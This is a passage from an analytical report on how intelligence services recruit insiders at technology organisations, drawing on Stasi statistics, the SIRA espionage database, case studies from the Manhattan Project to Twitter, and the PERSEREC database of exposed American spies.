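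The HV A's Sector for Science and Technology had around 260 full-time staff at the end of 1988. According to Glitz and Meyersson's *Industrial Espionage and Productivity* (2017), one department collected information on energy, biology and chemistry, a second on electronics, and a third on machine building and goods under Western embargo. A fourth evaluated the incoming information.

Spotting potential recruits often began with a request from a factory. In November 1986 the optics and electronics firm Carl Zeiss Jena asked the Stasi for documents and samples of the one-megabit memory chip, and the Stasi gave the request a number. In 1988 the sources "Zelter" and "Joker" delivered samples and manufacturing technology, and the Stasi recorded the request as partly fulfilled. Between 1977 and 1989 the firm received material worth more than 8 million Deutschmarks from the Stasi, which eventually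 set up a branch office on the firm's premises.

Most of the West German informants were male salaried employees, mainly engineers or people with science degrees. Many held mid-level posts, but the Stasi did not need a department head if a more junior engineer had the same drawings. Glitz and Meyersson name engineers and other staff at the aerospace firm MBB, at AEG-Telefunken and at Texas Instruments.

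Before August 1961, the Stasi could hide its people among the many East Germans who moved west. The Berlin Wall ended most of that movement, and the Stasi then relied more on finding recruits in West Germany, particularly at universities. A student had little to offer at first, but might have access for decades after graduating. Some West Germans agreed to work for the Stasi because a parent or close relative in the East already did.

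Visitors were also exposed. The UFJ, an anti-communist lawyers' organisation in West Berlin, described parties with plenty of alcohol at which West Germans signed joking dedications on postcards or beer mats. A woman who had attended would later mention these signatures in her letters. UFJ's *Agentenzentrale Staatssicherheitsdienst* (1961) cites a single witness for the claim that the Stasi won about 80% of its West German collaborators this way. The brochure was propaganda, and nothing in the later files or trials supports a figure anywhere near that high.

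The best-known method was the "Romeo", a man the Stasi sent to start a love affair with a woman who had access, typically a single secretary in Bonn. Romeos were probably less common than their fame suggests. In the HV A's own count for 1988, personal affection for the contact was the deciding motive for 7% of sources. Even if all of those sources were women, and women made up the usual quarter of the network, affection would explain only about 28% of the female sources. Individual cases could still do a lot of damage, because a minister's secretary might see most of what the minister saw.

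### Conviction, money and pressure

A draft Stasi guideline from 1959 called political conviction the main basis for recruiting in the West. It warned that a person who could be bought might sell himself again to a higher bidder, and that a person under blackmail had no reason to be loyal. The conviction could be Marxism, but a wish for peace was also enough, as was anger at West German rearmament or at former Nazis in public office.

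The HV A's statistics match the guideline closely. *Motivation for Intelligence-Service Work* (Müller-Enbergs, 2023) reports that 60% of the HV A's active West German sources in December 1988 had agreed out of political conviction, 27% for material reasons and 7% out of affection. Another 4% were "false flag" recruits, who had agreed believing they were helping someone else, and less than 1% had agreed under threat. West German officials published figures that show almost the reverse. One set, from 1960, attributes 43% of cases to threats and 14% to ideology, and another, for 1965, attributes 70% to threats.

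Figures on informants inside East Germany offer a comparison. Manfred Hempel, a senior Stasi officer, surveyed informants in the Potsdam district for a 1967 internal dissertation, and the Stasi later counted the motives of 166 prisoners who informed on their cellmates.

| People covered | Conviction or duty | Money or advantage | Pressure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active West German sources, HV A count, 1988 | 60% | 27% | under 1% |
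| About 500 West Germans on trial in the 1990s, Herbstritt's analysis | most | about 15% purely for money | 4 people |
| Exposed agents, West German figures, 1960 | 14% | 34% | 43% |
| Exposed agents, West German figures, 1965 | 3% | 25% | 70% |
| Potsdam informants, Hempel's survey, several answers allowed | 60.5% | 27.4% | 23.4% |
| Prison informants, Stasi count, 1987 | none listed | 45%, including 5% who hoped to leave for the West | 55% "reparation" |

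The West German figures come from agents who had been caught and who, as Müller-Enbergs points out, may have told officials what would help their case. Herbstritt saw the same thing in the trials of the 1990s, where many defendants said they had feared arrest or reprisals against relatives in the East. He rejects most of these claims, because a West German could go home and break off contact, and relatives did not suffer when someone did. Only four of roughly 500 had agreed under real duress, three of them after the Stasi arrested them on entering East Germany. His test is strict, since people can give in to a threat that nobody would have carried out. Still, outright blackmail of West Germans was rare according to both the trials and the HV A's own count, although defendants had every reason to claim otherwise.

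The 60% figure for conviction is less reliable. An officer filling in the questionnaire knew which answer headquarters preferred, and a source who took money could also say that he was working for peace. In a 1972 internal dissertation on the psychology of recruitment, the HV A colonel Klaus Rösler found an almost unmanageable number of motives and gave conviction less weight than the official guidelines did.

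Pressure was far more common where the Stasi controlled people's lives. Müller-Enbergs, cited by Herbstritt, estimates that between a quarter and a half of the informants living in East Germany had experienced some form of coercion. In prison, where the Stasi could influence the length of a sentence, the main category was "reparation", its term for letting people make up for an offence by cooperating. Officers probably used threats when they had the means and otherwise relied on persuasion. If so, the low share of threats in the West is weak evidence of what officers would do to an engineer who had family or property within their reach.

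Hempel's survey is unusual in linking informants' consent to the quality of their work. Among those who felt they had agreed freely, 13.7% did good work at the start and 4.2% did poor work. Among those who felt they had no free choice, 4.1% did good work and 10.4% did poor work. This supports Burkett's view that frightened agents do as little as they can, though Hempel rated more than four-fifths of each group as average. The number of people he surveyed is unknown, and they were answering the organisation that had recruited them.

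Rösler wrote that new West German agents commonly doubted their decision to cooperate soon after making it, and that officers often had to repeat all or part of the recruitment. Half of Hempel's informants remembered having doubts at the beginning, but only 28.6% said they still had them when he asked. In the West, by contrast, Herbstritt found that political conviction usually faded over an agent's career. Both sets of answers suited the people giving them, since an informant in 1967 had little to gain from telling the Stasi about his doubts, and a defendant in the 1990s had good reason to say he had lost faith in a state that no longer existed.

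### Refusals and inflated lists

The Stasi did record people who said no. The cover of *Verweigerung und Abbruch* (2022), the German Bundesarchiv's teaching pack on failed recruitments, shows an index card noting that someone had refused to cooperate. According to Müller-Enbergs, a 1973 study at the Stasi's law school found that 35% of the files on candidates who had refused contained no personal details an officer could have used to persuade them. Officers were supposed to investigate candidates for a year or more before asking them to cooperate, but only 15% of the cases in the study rested on a judgement of the candidate's honesty and reliability.

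The researchers evidently blamed poor preparation for some of the refusals. To test that, they would have needed the same percentage for candidates who agreed. If 35% of those candidates' files were equally thin, preparation made no visible difference. The figure also covers only people who refused, so it cannot be used to calculate what share of all candidates refused.

Müller-Enbergs reports that 11% of the prison informants refused to continue, citing personal or security reasons. They had good reason to, since other prisoners punished informers severely. But this figure covers only people who had already agreed to inform, and the Stasi had more power over them in prison than it ever had over an engineer in Munich.

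Most of the evidence about West Germans is gone, because the HV A destroyed almost its entire archive in the first half of 1990. Some of its papers survived in other Stasi departments, and prosecutors filled some of the gaps when they later investigated about 3,000 West German agents. But prosecutors were looking for people who had agreed to spy, so someone who refused and never told anyone would appear only in the destroyed files.

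The surviving lists of agents also need to be read with care, because officers had reasons to make them longer. Serov complained of colleagues who rushed to recruit a volunteer on the theory of "recruit him and get a good mark". The UFJ's brochure alleges that each Stasi officer had to recruit two agents a quarter, and that recruits counted only after signing a pledge. If true, this rule would have stopped officers from inventing recruits but also rewarded them for collecting signatures from people with nothing to offer.

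A name in the records may not belong to an agent. *Rosenholz*, Müller-Enbergs's study of the surviving HV A index, recounts how people assumed that everyone on one list had spied for East Germany. Markus Wolf, the HV A's long-time chief, said that only six of them had, and that the rest were targets or were there for other reasons. Wolf had former agents to protect, so his number may be too low, but registration alone could not show who had spied. *You Don't Have to Be Recruited to Work for Russian Intelligence*, in New Lines Magazine, describes a 1977 KGB manual on an intermediate category, "confidential contacts", who were useful to an officer without being full agents. Whether a service counts such people can considerably change how successful it appears.

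### What the stolen information was worth

One large HV A database, SIRA, survived by luck. Its science and technology section lists 189,725 documents, samples and reports that sources delivered between 1968 and 1989. Each entry gives the date, the source's code name and keywords for the contents. Deliveries peaked in 1988 at 15,658 items. Of the 151,627 items that Glitz and Meyersson could assign to an industry, about two-thirds concerned computers, electronics and office machines.

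The database names 2,968 sources. They delivered an average of 52.3 items each over their careers, but the median was only 4. These figures exclude recruits who delivered nothing, and including them would make the typical recruit look even less productive. The most prolific source, "Froebel", delivered 5,344 items between 1982 and 1989, but he worked at the East German embassy in Washington and was not an insider at a Western firm. Some of the other sources may not have been recruited insiders either.

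Glitz and Meyersson used SIRA to estimate what the information did for East German industry. They measured total factor productivity, which is the output a sector gets from a given amount of labour and capital. For each of 16 sectors, they compared West and East German productivity and asked whether the gap shrank after more stolen information arrived. In simplified form, they estimated

change in the productivity gap = β × (items received ÷ sector output) + other factors

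where a negative β means that espionage helped East Germany to catch up. The other factors include how far behind the sector was at the start and how many patents each country applied for, as a measure of its own research.

The Stasi may have spied most in sectors that were about to improve anyway, for instance because planners were also investing in them. To account for this, Glitz and Meyersson ran the estimate using only information from sources who were already active at the beginning of the period, whom the Stasi could not have recruited in response to later plans. They also used cases in which a source suddenly stopped delivering. Both methods gave somewhat larger effects than the basic estimate. As a check, they tested for an effect on the gap between West Germany and other developed countries, which East German spying should not have affected, and found none.

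In the final version, published in the *American Economic Review* in 2020, Glitz and Meyersson estimate that the ratio of East German to West German productivity would have been 13.3% lower at the end of the Cold War without industrial espionage. For example, if East German factories were half as productive as West German ones, they would have been about 43% as productive without it. Relatively few high-quality items produced most of the gain, and sectors already close to the West German level gained most.

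That last finding may help to explain why the Soviet Union seems to have got less out of its spying. The Diplomat's *How Does Industrial Espionage Affect Economic Growth* (2017) notes that Soviet industry often struggled to use what its spies brought back, and that many acquisitions led to technical dead ends. A factory can copy a chip only if it has the machines, the materials and people who understand the process. Spying also tended to displace East Germany's own research. The historian Kristie Macrakis considers the whole East German programme a failure for that reason, and because the secrecy that protected sources kept results from the scientists who needed them. Glitz and Meyersson agree that spying damaged research but find that the gains were larger.

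*The benefits of industrial espionage*, a summary from the Barcelona School of Economics, lists reasons to be cautious about applying the result today. East Germany had few legal ways to get the same technology because it had a planned economy and faced a broad trade embargo. The methods of spying have also changed fundamentally since then.

None of this measures how often approaches succeeded. SIRA covers information that had already reached East Berlin, so an engineer who turned the Stasi down left no trace in it. Because a few good items accounted for most of the benefit, the Stasi could have failed with nearly everyone it approached and still narrowed the gap by the same amount.

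## Cases from technology organisations

The surviving East German records show how much a source delivered, but seldom how an engineer came to hand over the first document. Trials and official inquiries are better for that, because witnesses have to describe meetings, requests and payments in order. The main questions in each case are who made first contact and through whom, what reason they gave, what they offered, how the requests grew, how soon protected information changed hands, and how it ended. Nearly all of these details are known for one American engineer's case, but very few are known for a Dutch case from 2020.

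### The Manhattan Project

In the wartime Manhattan Project, the United States built the atomic bomb with British and Canadian partners. *Soviet Atomic Espionage* (1951), a staff study by Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, named three people with access who had definitely passed secrets to the Soviet Union: the physicists Klaus Fuchs and Allan Nunn May and the machinist David Greenglass. It added the physicist Bruno Pontecorvo because he had disappeared behind the Iron Curtain in 1950 with everything he knew. The staff estimated that the four had together advanced the Soviet programme by at least 18 months.

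Fuchs, a German communist who had fled to Britain, approached Soviet intelligence himself. In 1941, soon after joining British research on the bomb, he asked a fellow exile to put him in touch with them. He was already an agent when he came to America with the British mission, and the Americans accepted Britain's assurance about him without further inquiry. In 1944 he worked in New York on gaseous diffusion, the method of separating uranium that the United States later relied on, and in August he moved to Los Alamos, the laboratory in New Mexico that designed the bomb. Nobody had to press him for larger secrets, because his postings gave him access to them. Harry Gold, a courier, collected his papers and spoken reports in New York, Boston and Santa Fe. The arrangement lasted until a lead developed in America exposed Fuchs, and a British court sent him to prison in 1950.

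Theodore Hall, a physicist at Los Alamos, also volunteered. In October 1944, when he had just turned 19 and was on leave in New York, he and a college friend went looking for a Soviet contact. They found a journalist who worked for Soviet intelligence, and Hall gave him a report on the laboratory before the leave was over. He later explained that he had feared an American monopoly of the bomb. The FBI questioned him in 1951, but its main evidence was decoded Soviet telegrams that the government did not want to reveal in court, and prosecutors never charged him. The Joint Committee's study, published in April 1951, did not include him in its list of known betrayers. Hall's role became public only in the 1990s, so for more than forty years any count of the project's spies based on published sources would have missed one of the most important.

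Greenglass, an Army sergeant who made moulds for the bomb's high-explosive lenses, was recruited through his family. He had joined the Young Communist League in 1938. He testified that his sister Ethel Rosenberg and her husband Julius helped persuade him, and his wife Ruth admitted that she also helped. Ruth brought him the request when she visited New Mexico in November 1944. He said he refused at first and agreed the next morning. Gold paid him $500 the following June. Decades later Greenglass said he had lied in court about part of his sister's role to protect his wife, so his account of who persuaded him is not fully reliable.

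Greenglass helped his handlers spot potential recruits. According to the Joint Committee, he gave Gold sketches of his work, a list of scientists at Los Alamos, and a second list of people there who he thought might be willing to become Soviet agents. If anyone on the second list refused an approach, that refusal would count toward the total number of approaches, which is unknown but needed to calculate a success rate.

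A courier such as Gold hides the intelligence officer, but Gold also connected two sources, Fuchs and Greenglass, who could not otherwise have betrayed each other. Fuchs described Gold to the FBI, which arrested Gold in May 1950, and Gold's information helped lead agents to Greenglass in June. The Soviet officials who directed Gold also had cover jobs. One worked for Amtorg, a Soviet purchasing agency in New York, and his successor was a vice consul.

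The approach to Robert Oppenheimer, who became director of Los Alamos, lasted only minutes. In the winter of 1942–43 his friend Haakon Chevalier, who then taught at the University of California, came to dinner in Berkeley. When they were alone in the kitchen, Chevalier told him that George Eltenton, who worked for the Shell Development Corporation, had a way of getting technical information to the Russians. Oppenheimer strongly refused to take part, according to the summary of the hearing record in *In the Matter of J. Robert Oppenheimer*. An investigator told a congressional committee in 1947 that Eltenton had wanted to know about work at the university's radiation laboratory (transcript on the archive site Lantern, 1947). Chevalier maintained that he had only meant to warn his friend, which would mean that Eltenton had relied on an unwilling intermediary.

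The cases of David Greenglass and Oppenheimer suggest that left-wing sympathies alone did not determine how someone responded to a request. Both men had moved in communist circles and were approached by someone they trusted, but Greenglass agreed overnight while Oppenheimer refused on the spot. In testimony quoted in Time's *The Oppenheimer Case*, Oppenheimer described Chevalier as a "fellow traveler", so Chevalier's sympathy for the cause had not kept the two apart. However, Ruth Greenglass had travelled across the country with a definite request from relatives, whereas Chevalier passed on a remark and let the matter drop. Oppenheimer also had much more to lose.

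Oppenheimer did not report the conversation at the time. When he told Army security officers about Eltenton in August 1943, he withheld Chevalier's name and said that an intermediary had approached three people, a story he later admitted inventing. In 1954 the Atomic Energy Commission revoked his clearance, partly because of this incident. We know about the refusal because he eventually mentioned it and was famous enough for a government board to examine it that year. A junior physicist who refused a similar approach from a friend would probably have left no record.

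### William Bell and his tennis partner

The most detailed account of a slow recruitment concerns William Bell, a radar engineer at Hughes Aircraft in Los Angeles. The US Defense Security Institute reconstructed the case mainly from a trial transcript, and its study is available on The Black Vault, a website that collects declassified documents. The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *Transfer of United States High Technology to the Soviet Union* (1982) also includes Bell's sworn testimony.

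Bell was 57, held a Secret clearance and had worked for Hughes for 25 years. His 19-year-old son had died after a camping accident in Mexico. Bell had then divorced, gone bankrupt, and returned from a European posting to find that younger colleagues were in favour and he was in what he called "a quiet back room". In autumn 1977 he met Marian Zacharski by the swimming pool of their apartment complex. Zacharski was in his mid-twenties and managed the West Coast branch of Polamco, an American-registered company that sold Polish machine tools. The company did real business, worth about $30 million a year by 1981. They began to play tennis every day, and Bell came to regard Zacharski, who was about the age of his estranged elder son, as his best friend.

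For most of a year Zacharski asked for nothing. In mid-1978 he asked Bell for introductions to possible customers, and Bell gave Zacharski's name to a purchasing manager at Hughes and contacted people at two other aerospace firms. Zacharski paid him about $5,000 for this. Bell testified at the trial that being paid so much for so little had made him very suspicious, and agreed that it had also made him very glad. The two men began to discuss a permanent consulting job.

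Zacharski first asked for the Hughes company newspaper and then for a technical publicity sheet, both openly published. Bell then started bringing documents that Zacharski had not asked for by name but that Bell could tell his friend would like to see. In October or November 1978, at the tennis court, he lent Zacharski a Secret summary of a new weapon system for tanks, with a radar that enemies would find hard to detect. Bell had written the summary and was proud of it. On another occasion he stamped an unclassified document Secret himself "to make it look more important".

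The first Secret document therefore came about a year after the first meeting, but only four or five months after the first request. A former FBI officer testified that a recruiter has to move the target from friendship to exchange, and from open to restricted material. The consulting job did both by making payment seem normal and letting Bell tell himself that he was helping a company with ordinary industrial espionage, which he believed all aerospace firms practised. This fits Burkett's principles of reciprocation and gradual commitment, but neither fully explains the stamp. Bell wanted an intelligent reader to admire his work, and he felt that nobody at Hughes did.

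Bell received larger payments after he began passing secrets. When the owner of the apartment complex started selling the units, Zacharski brought Bell $12,000 in envelopes for a deposit. In summer 1979 he asked Bell to photograph documents and take the film to Austria. That November, in Innsbruck, two Polish officers paid Bell $7,000 and showed him a photograph of his wife and stepson. One of them said he would take care of anyone who got out of line. Bell made three more trips. On the last, to Geneva in April 1981, he delivered film about the "quiet radar", which he considered the most damaging thing he gave away.

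The threat came two years after the friendship began. Bell insisted that his motive had always been money, but he also said he was afraid for his family if he stopped delivering. Fear made it harder for him to stop, though Burkett is probably right that it is a poor reason to start spying. On one trip to the east of the country, Bell went to see a man he trusted at DARPA, the US military's research agency, hoping to confide in him, but the man was out. Bell doubted that he would have had the nerve anyway, but said it was the closest he came to giving himself up.

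Bell cooperated with the Polish officers but did not fulfil many of their requests. They wanted him to take a job at DARPA, meet a Warsaw professor and travel to Mexico City, and he did none of these. They also asked for documents he could not get, and most of what he delivered was material he already had at hand. The officers knew the identification numbers of documents at Hughes and Westinghouse, and Zacharski knew when Bell got a new boss. They may have had a second source, though Zacharski was a salesman with many contacts in the industry and could have learned some of this legitimately.

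Newsweek's *Poland's Man in Playa Del Ray* (1981) reported an agreement to pay Bell $3,000 a month plus $60,000 a year. At that rate he would have earned about $150,000 between the first Innsbruck meeting and his arrest, but sources usually put the total he received at $110,000. Payments mentioned at the trial added up to slightly less, while Bell's own estimates ranged from $170,000 to $470,000. Even the highest figure is far less than the cost of developing a radar.

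Accounts differ on how early the authorities could have stopped the operation. Newsweek wrote that the FBI suspected Zacharski almost from his arrival and knew by early 1979 that Hughes documents were reaching Polish agents. Bell complained to the senators that it would have been much easier to warn him. But according to a book extract on CrimeReads, the FBI got hardly any evidence from 250 days of surveillance, and a Polish CIA source provided the tip that exposed the operation. FBI agents confronted Bell on 23 June 1981, and he confessed that afternoon. He wore a hidden recorder to a last meeting with Zacharski, who was arrested on 28 June. Bell was sentenced to eight years in prison and Zacharski to life. In June 1985 the United States released Zacharski and three other Eastern bloc spies in return for 25 prisoners, as reported in the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Swaps 4 Spies for 25 Jailed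 in East Bloc* (1985).

The Defense Security Institute presented the case as a carefully planned operation by a master persuader. CrimeReads calls Zacharski an "accidental agent" and says American investigators were wrong to think he had worked for Polish intelligence from the start. If so, he may have befriended Bell without a plan during the patient first year and only later had a reason to use him. Bell's experience would have been much the same, but the case would be weaker evidence that trained patience wins over engineers.

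### A lecture invitation for a GE engineer

Xu Yanjun was a deputy division director in the Jiangsu provincial branch of China's Ministry of State Security, the country's main civilian intelligence service. Prosecutors alleged that from December 2013 he recruited experts at several Western aviation companies (Associated Press, *Jury Convicts Chinese National in Aviation Espionage Case*). One target was GE Aviation in Cincinnati, which had developed a composite jet-engine fan. According to the indictment, summarised in AIN's *U.S. DOJ* (2018), Xu used false names and offered engineers all-expenses-paid seminars at the Nanjing University of Aeronautics and Astronautics.

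A lecture invitation is good cover because most of it is real. The university exists, engineers often give talks abroad, and hosts normally pay for the trip. The audience can ask technical questions without arousing suspicion, and the speaker may enjoy answering them. Unlike Hanna's consultancy, a university hardly needs a reason to want an engineer's opinion.

In 2017 a GE engineer accepted such an invitation. In Nanjing he met Xu, who used the name Qu Hui and posed as an official of a provincial science association. The engineer received his expenses and a fee. The FBI found out about the trip and alerted GE, and the engineer agreed to cooperate. When Xu asked in January 2018 for information on system specifications and design processes, GE allowed a two-page document marked as proprietary to be sent to him. Xu then asked for a list of the files on the engineer's work computer. According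 to the law firm Alston & Bird, he eventually asked the engineer to bring the computer to a meeting. The FBI, by then writing as the engineer, lured Xu to Belgium, where police arrested him in 2018.

The requests escalated much as they had with Bell, from a talk to a document to a whole computer, in about a year. But for the later part of that year Xu was corresponding with the FBI, so his messages are good evidence of how fast he wanted to go but no evidence of how far the engineer would have gone if left alone. If the engineer had stopped replying, Xu would have lost one prospect. Because GE cooperated, he was imprisoned, and prosecutors explained his methods in open court.

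In November 2021 the jury convicted Xu of conspiring and attempting to commit economic espionage and steal trade secrets. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Jury Convicts Chinese Intelligence Officer of Espionage Crimes* describes him as the first Chinese intelligence officer to be extradited to the United States for trial. A judge sentenced him to 20 years, and an appeals court upheld the verdict and sentence in August 2024. Three months later President Biden granted him clemency as part of a prisoner exchange, so, like Zacharski, he served only a few years.

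Two related cases involve other work by the same branch. Ji Chaoqun, a Chinese student in Chicago whom Xu handled, bought background reports in 2015 on eight people born in China or Taiwan, most of whom worked for American defence contractors or had retired from them. His assignment belongs to the spotting and assessing stages. A jury convicted him in 2022 of acting as an unregistered Chinese agent. In a separate indictment, American prosecutors alleged that officers of the Jiangsu branch used two employees at a French aerospace company's office in Suzhou to help plant malicious software on its network. In the alleged scheme, which has not come to trial, the employees did not need to carry out any documents.

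### Saudi Arabia's sources at Twitter

In the Twitter case, the buyer wanted to identify the people behind certain accounts. Ahmad Abouammo managed Twitter's partnerships with prominent media users in the Middle East and North Africa from 2013 to 2015. The job gave him access to a tool that could retrieve users' private identifying data, according to Collins's (2026) preview of Abouammo's Supreme Court appeal.

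The Saudi official who cultivated Abouammo, Bader al-Asaker, ran the private office of Mohammed bin Salman, now the crown prince. Al-Asaker could approach him without inventing a firm as cover, because Abouammo's job was to look after important people in the region. The two met in London in December 2014, and al-Asaker gave him a watch worth about $20,000. Prosecutors showed that Abouammo then repeatedly looked up an influential critic of the Saudi royal family. He also received $300,000 in bank transfers, some of it through an account in Lebanon in a relative's name. The progression from business contact to private data took months, with perhaps a few weeks between the gift and the first search.

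Ali Alzabarah, a Saudi engineer at Twitter, is accused of acting even faster. According to the FBI's complaint, Ahmed Almutairi, who ran a social-media marketing business, acted as a go-between and arranged for Alzabarah to meet the same official in Washington in May 2015. The complaint alleges that Alzabarah began looking up users' data within a week of his return and had accessed more than 6,000 accounts by November. His job was to keep the site running, which did not require looking up users' data. Managers confronted him in December and put him on leave, and he flew to Saudi Arabia the next day. He and Almutairi have never stood trial in the United States, so the claims against them remain allegations.

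A radar engineer has to find, copy and explain documents, whereas an employee with the right permissions can find out who runs an account with one search. That difference may explain the speed better than anything in the two men's characters. But using the company's systems also left a record of what Alzabarah opened.

In 2022 a jury convicted Abouammo of acting as a Saudi agent and of other offences, but acquitted him on some counts. He received a sentence of more than three years. A federal appeals court upheld the conviction in 2024 but told the trial judge to reconsider the sentence, according to Bloomberg Government's *Supreme Court to Hear Ex-Twitter Employee’s Saudi Spying Case* (2025). The Supreme Court then considered where he could be tried for falsifying a document. When FBI agents came to his home in Seattle, he had given them a false invoice that made a Saudi payment look like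 a consulting fee, but prosecutors tried him for this in San Francisco along with the other charges. On 11 June 2026 the justices ruled unanimously that a trial for falsifying a document must take place where the defendant falsified it, according to *SCOTUS* (2026), a summary for federal defence lawyers. The ruling meant that San Francisco was the wrong place to try the invoice charge, but it did not concern the evidence that he had worked for Saudi Arabia.

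### A Russian network in Dutch high technology

In December 2020 the Dutch security service, AIVD, announced that it had broken up a Russian operation in the country's high-technology sector. An officer of the SVR, Russia's civilian foreign intelligence service, had worked under diplomatic cover at the embassy in The Hague. According to the service's statement (AIVD, 2020), he contacted people who had access to sensitive information and built a "substantial" network of current and former employees, some of whom he paid. His interests included artificial intelligence, semiconductors and nanotechnology. A second SVR officer at the embassy supported him, and the Netherlands expelled both.

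The AIVD confronted the sources to make them stop, informed several companies and a higher-education institution, and sent a report on one source to the immigration service. It named nobody, so the public does not know how many sources there were, what reason the officer gave them, or what they handed over. The AIVD thought the officer had very likely harmed the organisations involved. The Russian embassy replied that the Dutch had shown no evidence of illegal activity, according to RFE/RL's *Netherlands Orders Expulsion Of Two Alleged Russian Spies Who Targeted Tech Sector* (2020).

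The law partly explains the silence. In 2020, passing on state or trade secrets was already a crime in the Netherlands, but secretly working with a foreign intelligence service was not a crime in itself. If an engineer accepted cash from a Russian officer for information that was sensitive but not legally secret, a prosecutor might have had nothing to charge. The government promised to change this, and a wider espionage law took effect in 2025. The AIVD considered the operation damaging, but it produced no trial, so anyone who estimates the success of Russian approaches from convictions would miss this network.

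### Talent programmes

Zacharski's company and Xu's seminars operated openly but had a hidden purpose. Talent programmes are a harder case because their purpose is usually open too. Many countries offer experts abroad a job, a grant or money to start a company, and say they want the experts' knowledge. The best-known programme is China's Thousand Talents Plan, which began in 2008 and allowed many members to keep their posts abroad and work in China for part of the year.

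The US Senate subcommittee that had questioned Bell published an inquiry into these programmes in November 2019. It counted about 200 Chinese talent plans and reported that Thousand Talents had recruited some 7,000 people by 2017. Some of the contracts it examined required members to keep the terms secret, recruit colleagues, or give the Chinese institution rights to work done in America. Some members had set up "shadow labs" in China that duplicated research paid for by American taxpayers. One member at a US national laboratory took 30,000 electronic files before leaving for China.

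An open arrangement often starts to become covert when a professor leaves a part-time post out of a grant application, perhaps because the contract requires secrecy or the American funder might object. If the Chinese institution later asks for unpublished data, refusing is riskier because the institution could reveal the post. Bell was in a similar position after his first envelope. A clause that rewards members for bringing in colleagues also gives the programme a list of promising names, like the one Greenglass wrote, though the member may see this as ordinary academic networking.

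The main objection to treating the programmes as espionage is that most participants broke no law. Joining was legal, universities often encouraged it, and many members listed the post on their public CVs. Under its China Initiative, which ran from 2018 to 2022, the Justice Department charged several academics over undisclosed ties but did not charge them with stealing secrets. A jury convicted the Harvard chemist Charles Lieber of lying about his part in Thousand Talents and of tax offences. Prosecutors dropped all charges against Gang Chen, an engineer at MIT. Critics argued that the campaign frightened innocent scientists of Chinese origin, some of whom left the United States.

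The inquiry's examples cannot refute that objection, because its staff chose them to illustrate the danger. If, hypothetically, 70 of the 7,000 members had taken protected information, that would have been serious, but still only 1% of members. In 2022 Congress adopted a more selective test, barring people in "malign" foreign talent programmes from federal research grants. It defined malign programmes partly by their terms, such as a duty to conceal the post or to transfer research without permission. Membership may still help show intent. When prosecutors tried Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer who took files on AI systems, they used his application to a Shanghai talent programme as evidence of whom he meant to benefit.

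A state that sponsors a talent programme may obtain stolen files, but it also gains from members' experience, their lectures and the students they train, all of which may be lawful. The programme can therefore achieve its advertised purpose through a legitimate laboratory alone. This differs from a covert approach, which has mostly failed if the target provides only an honest consulting report.

### Comparing the cases

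The table compares the cases. Times run from the first known approach, or from the insider's own first move, unless otherwise noted.

| Insider | First move | Channel | What was on offer | Time until protected information passed | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fuchs | Fuchs | Fellow exile, later a courier | A cause | Short, exact time unclear | Prison |
| Hall | Hall | College friend and a journalist | A cause | Within one period of leave | Never charged |
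| Greenglass | The Rosenbergs, by his account | His wife | A cause, later $500 | About a day | Prison |
| Oppenheimer | Eltenton | A friend | Nothing on record | Never | Refused |
| Bell | Zacharski | Neighbour with a machinery firm | Friendship, a consulting job, about $110,000 | About a year | Prison |
| GE engineer | Xu and the university | Lecture invitation | Expenses and a fee | Under a year, with GE choosing the document | Xu's arrest |
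| Abouammo | Saudi official | Normal business contact | A watch and $300,000 | Perhaps weeks after the watch | Conviction |
| Alzabarah (alleged) | Saudi official | Marketing businessman | Not established in court | About a week after the meeting | Left the country |
| Dutch sources | Russian officer | Embassy diplomat | Cash for some | Unknown | Officers expelled |

Most of the insiders were approached by someone already in their life or with a normal reason to contact them. The table cannot show whether strangers do worse, because cold approaches that fail immediately rarely lead to a trial or a book, and so would be missing even if they were the most common kind. It is just as hard to generalise about how long recruitment took. Those who believed in the cause acted within days and Bell took a year, which fits the idea that recruiting someone with money takes a longer friendship, but the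 Twitter cases do not fit it.

Two of the nine rows are failures from the adversary's point of view, but 22% is not an estimate of how often approaches fail, because the table includes only cases that became public. Oppenheimer's refusal is on record because he was prominent, and the GE case is on record because the company and the FBI turned a promising contact into a trap. Among the successes, Hall's case stayed out of public view for decades, and the Dutch sources share one row because nobody outside the intelligence services knows how many cases they represent.

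Bell's case does not give a success rate either, because the number of people Zacharski tried to recruit was unknown even to Bell. The apartment complex had about 525 units, many of them home to defence workers, and Bell told the senators that Zacharski was constantly trying to meet others. Zacharski's success rate would be 100% if he seriously courted only Bell, but 5% if he courted twenty engineers and recruited one, and the trial would have looked the same in both cases.

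## Databases of exposed spies

To find out whether cases like William Bell's are typical, researchers have listed every exposed spy they can find and recorded the same facts about each, such as who made first contact and whether the spy was paid. The lists describe fairly well how exposed spies started, but they are weaker evidence about spies in general, because some kinds of spy are easier to catch than others and each list has its own rule for whom to include.

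### A database of 209 Americans

The best-known database belongs to PERSEREC, a research centre that the US Defense Department set up in 1986 after the arrest of John Walker, a Navy spy who had recruited his son. The centre's first public report, *Americans Who Spied Against Their Country Since World War II* (Wood and Wiskoff, 1992), covers 117 people. Its fourth, *The Expanding Spectrum of Espionage by Americans* (Herbig, 2017), covers 209 US citizens whose cases had come to light by 2015.

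Most of the 209 were convicted of espionage, attempted espionage or a related crime. Herbig also includes people who defected, died before trial, received immunity or pleaded guilty to a lesser offence, if the evidence of spying was clear. Bell meets these criteria, but Zacharski does not, because he was Polish. Since 2008 the reports have paid more attention to other offences, such as leaking to the press, breaking export controls and acting as an unregistered foreign agent. The information comes mainly from newspapers, biographies and published case histories.

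Herbig groups people by the year they began spying, not the year they were arrested. Each percentage below is a share of the people in that group for whom the relevant information is known.

| | Began 1947–1979 | Began 1980–1989 | Began 1990–2015 |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 68 | 74 | 67 |
| Passed information | 62 (91%) | 45 (61%) | 48 (72%) |
| Intercepted before passing any | 6 (9%) | 29 (39%) | 19 (28%) |
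| Spied for five years or more | 25 (37%) | 19 (26%) | 12 (18%) |
| Volunteered | 34 (51%) | 47 (64%) | 39 (59%) |
| Recruited | 33 (49%) | 27 (36%) | 27 (41%) |
| Recruited by a foreign intelligence service | 26 (39%) | 15 (20%) | 16 (24%) |
| Recruited by family or friends | 7 (10%) | 12 (16%) | 11 (17%) |
| Began by contacting an embassy | 17 (26%) | 28 (39%) | 13 (23%) |
| Began over the internet | 0 | 1 (1%) | 6 (11%) |

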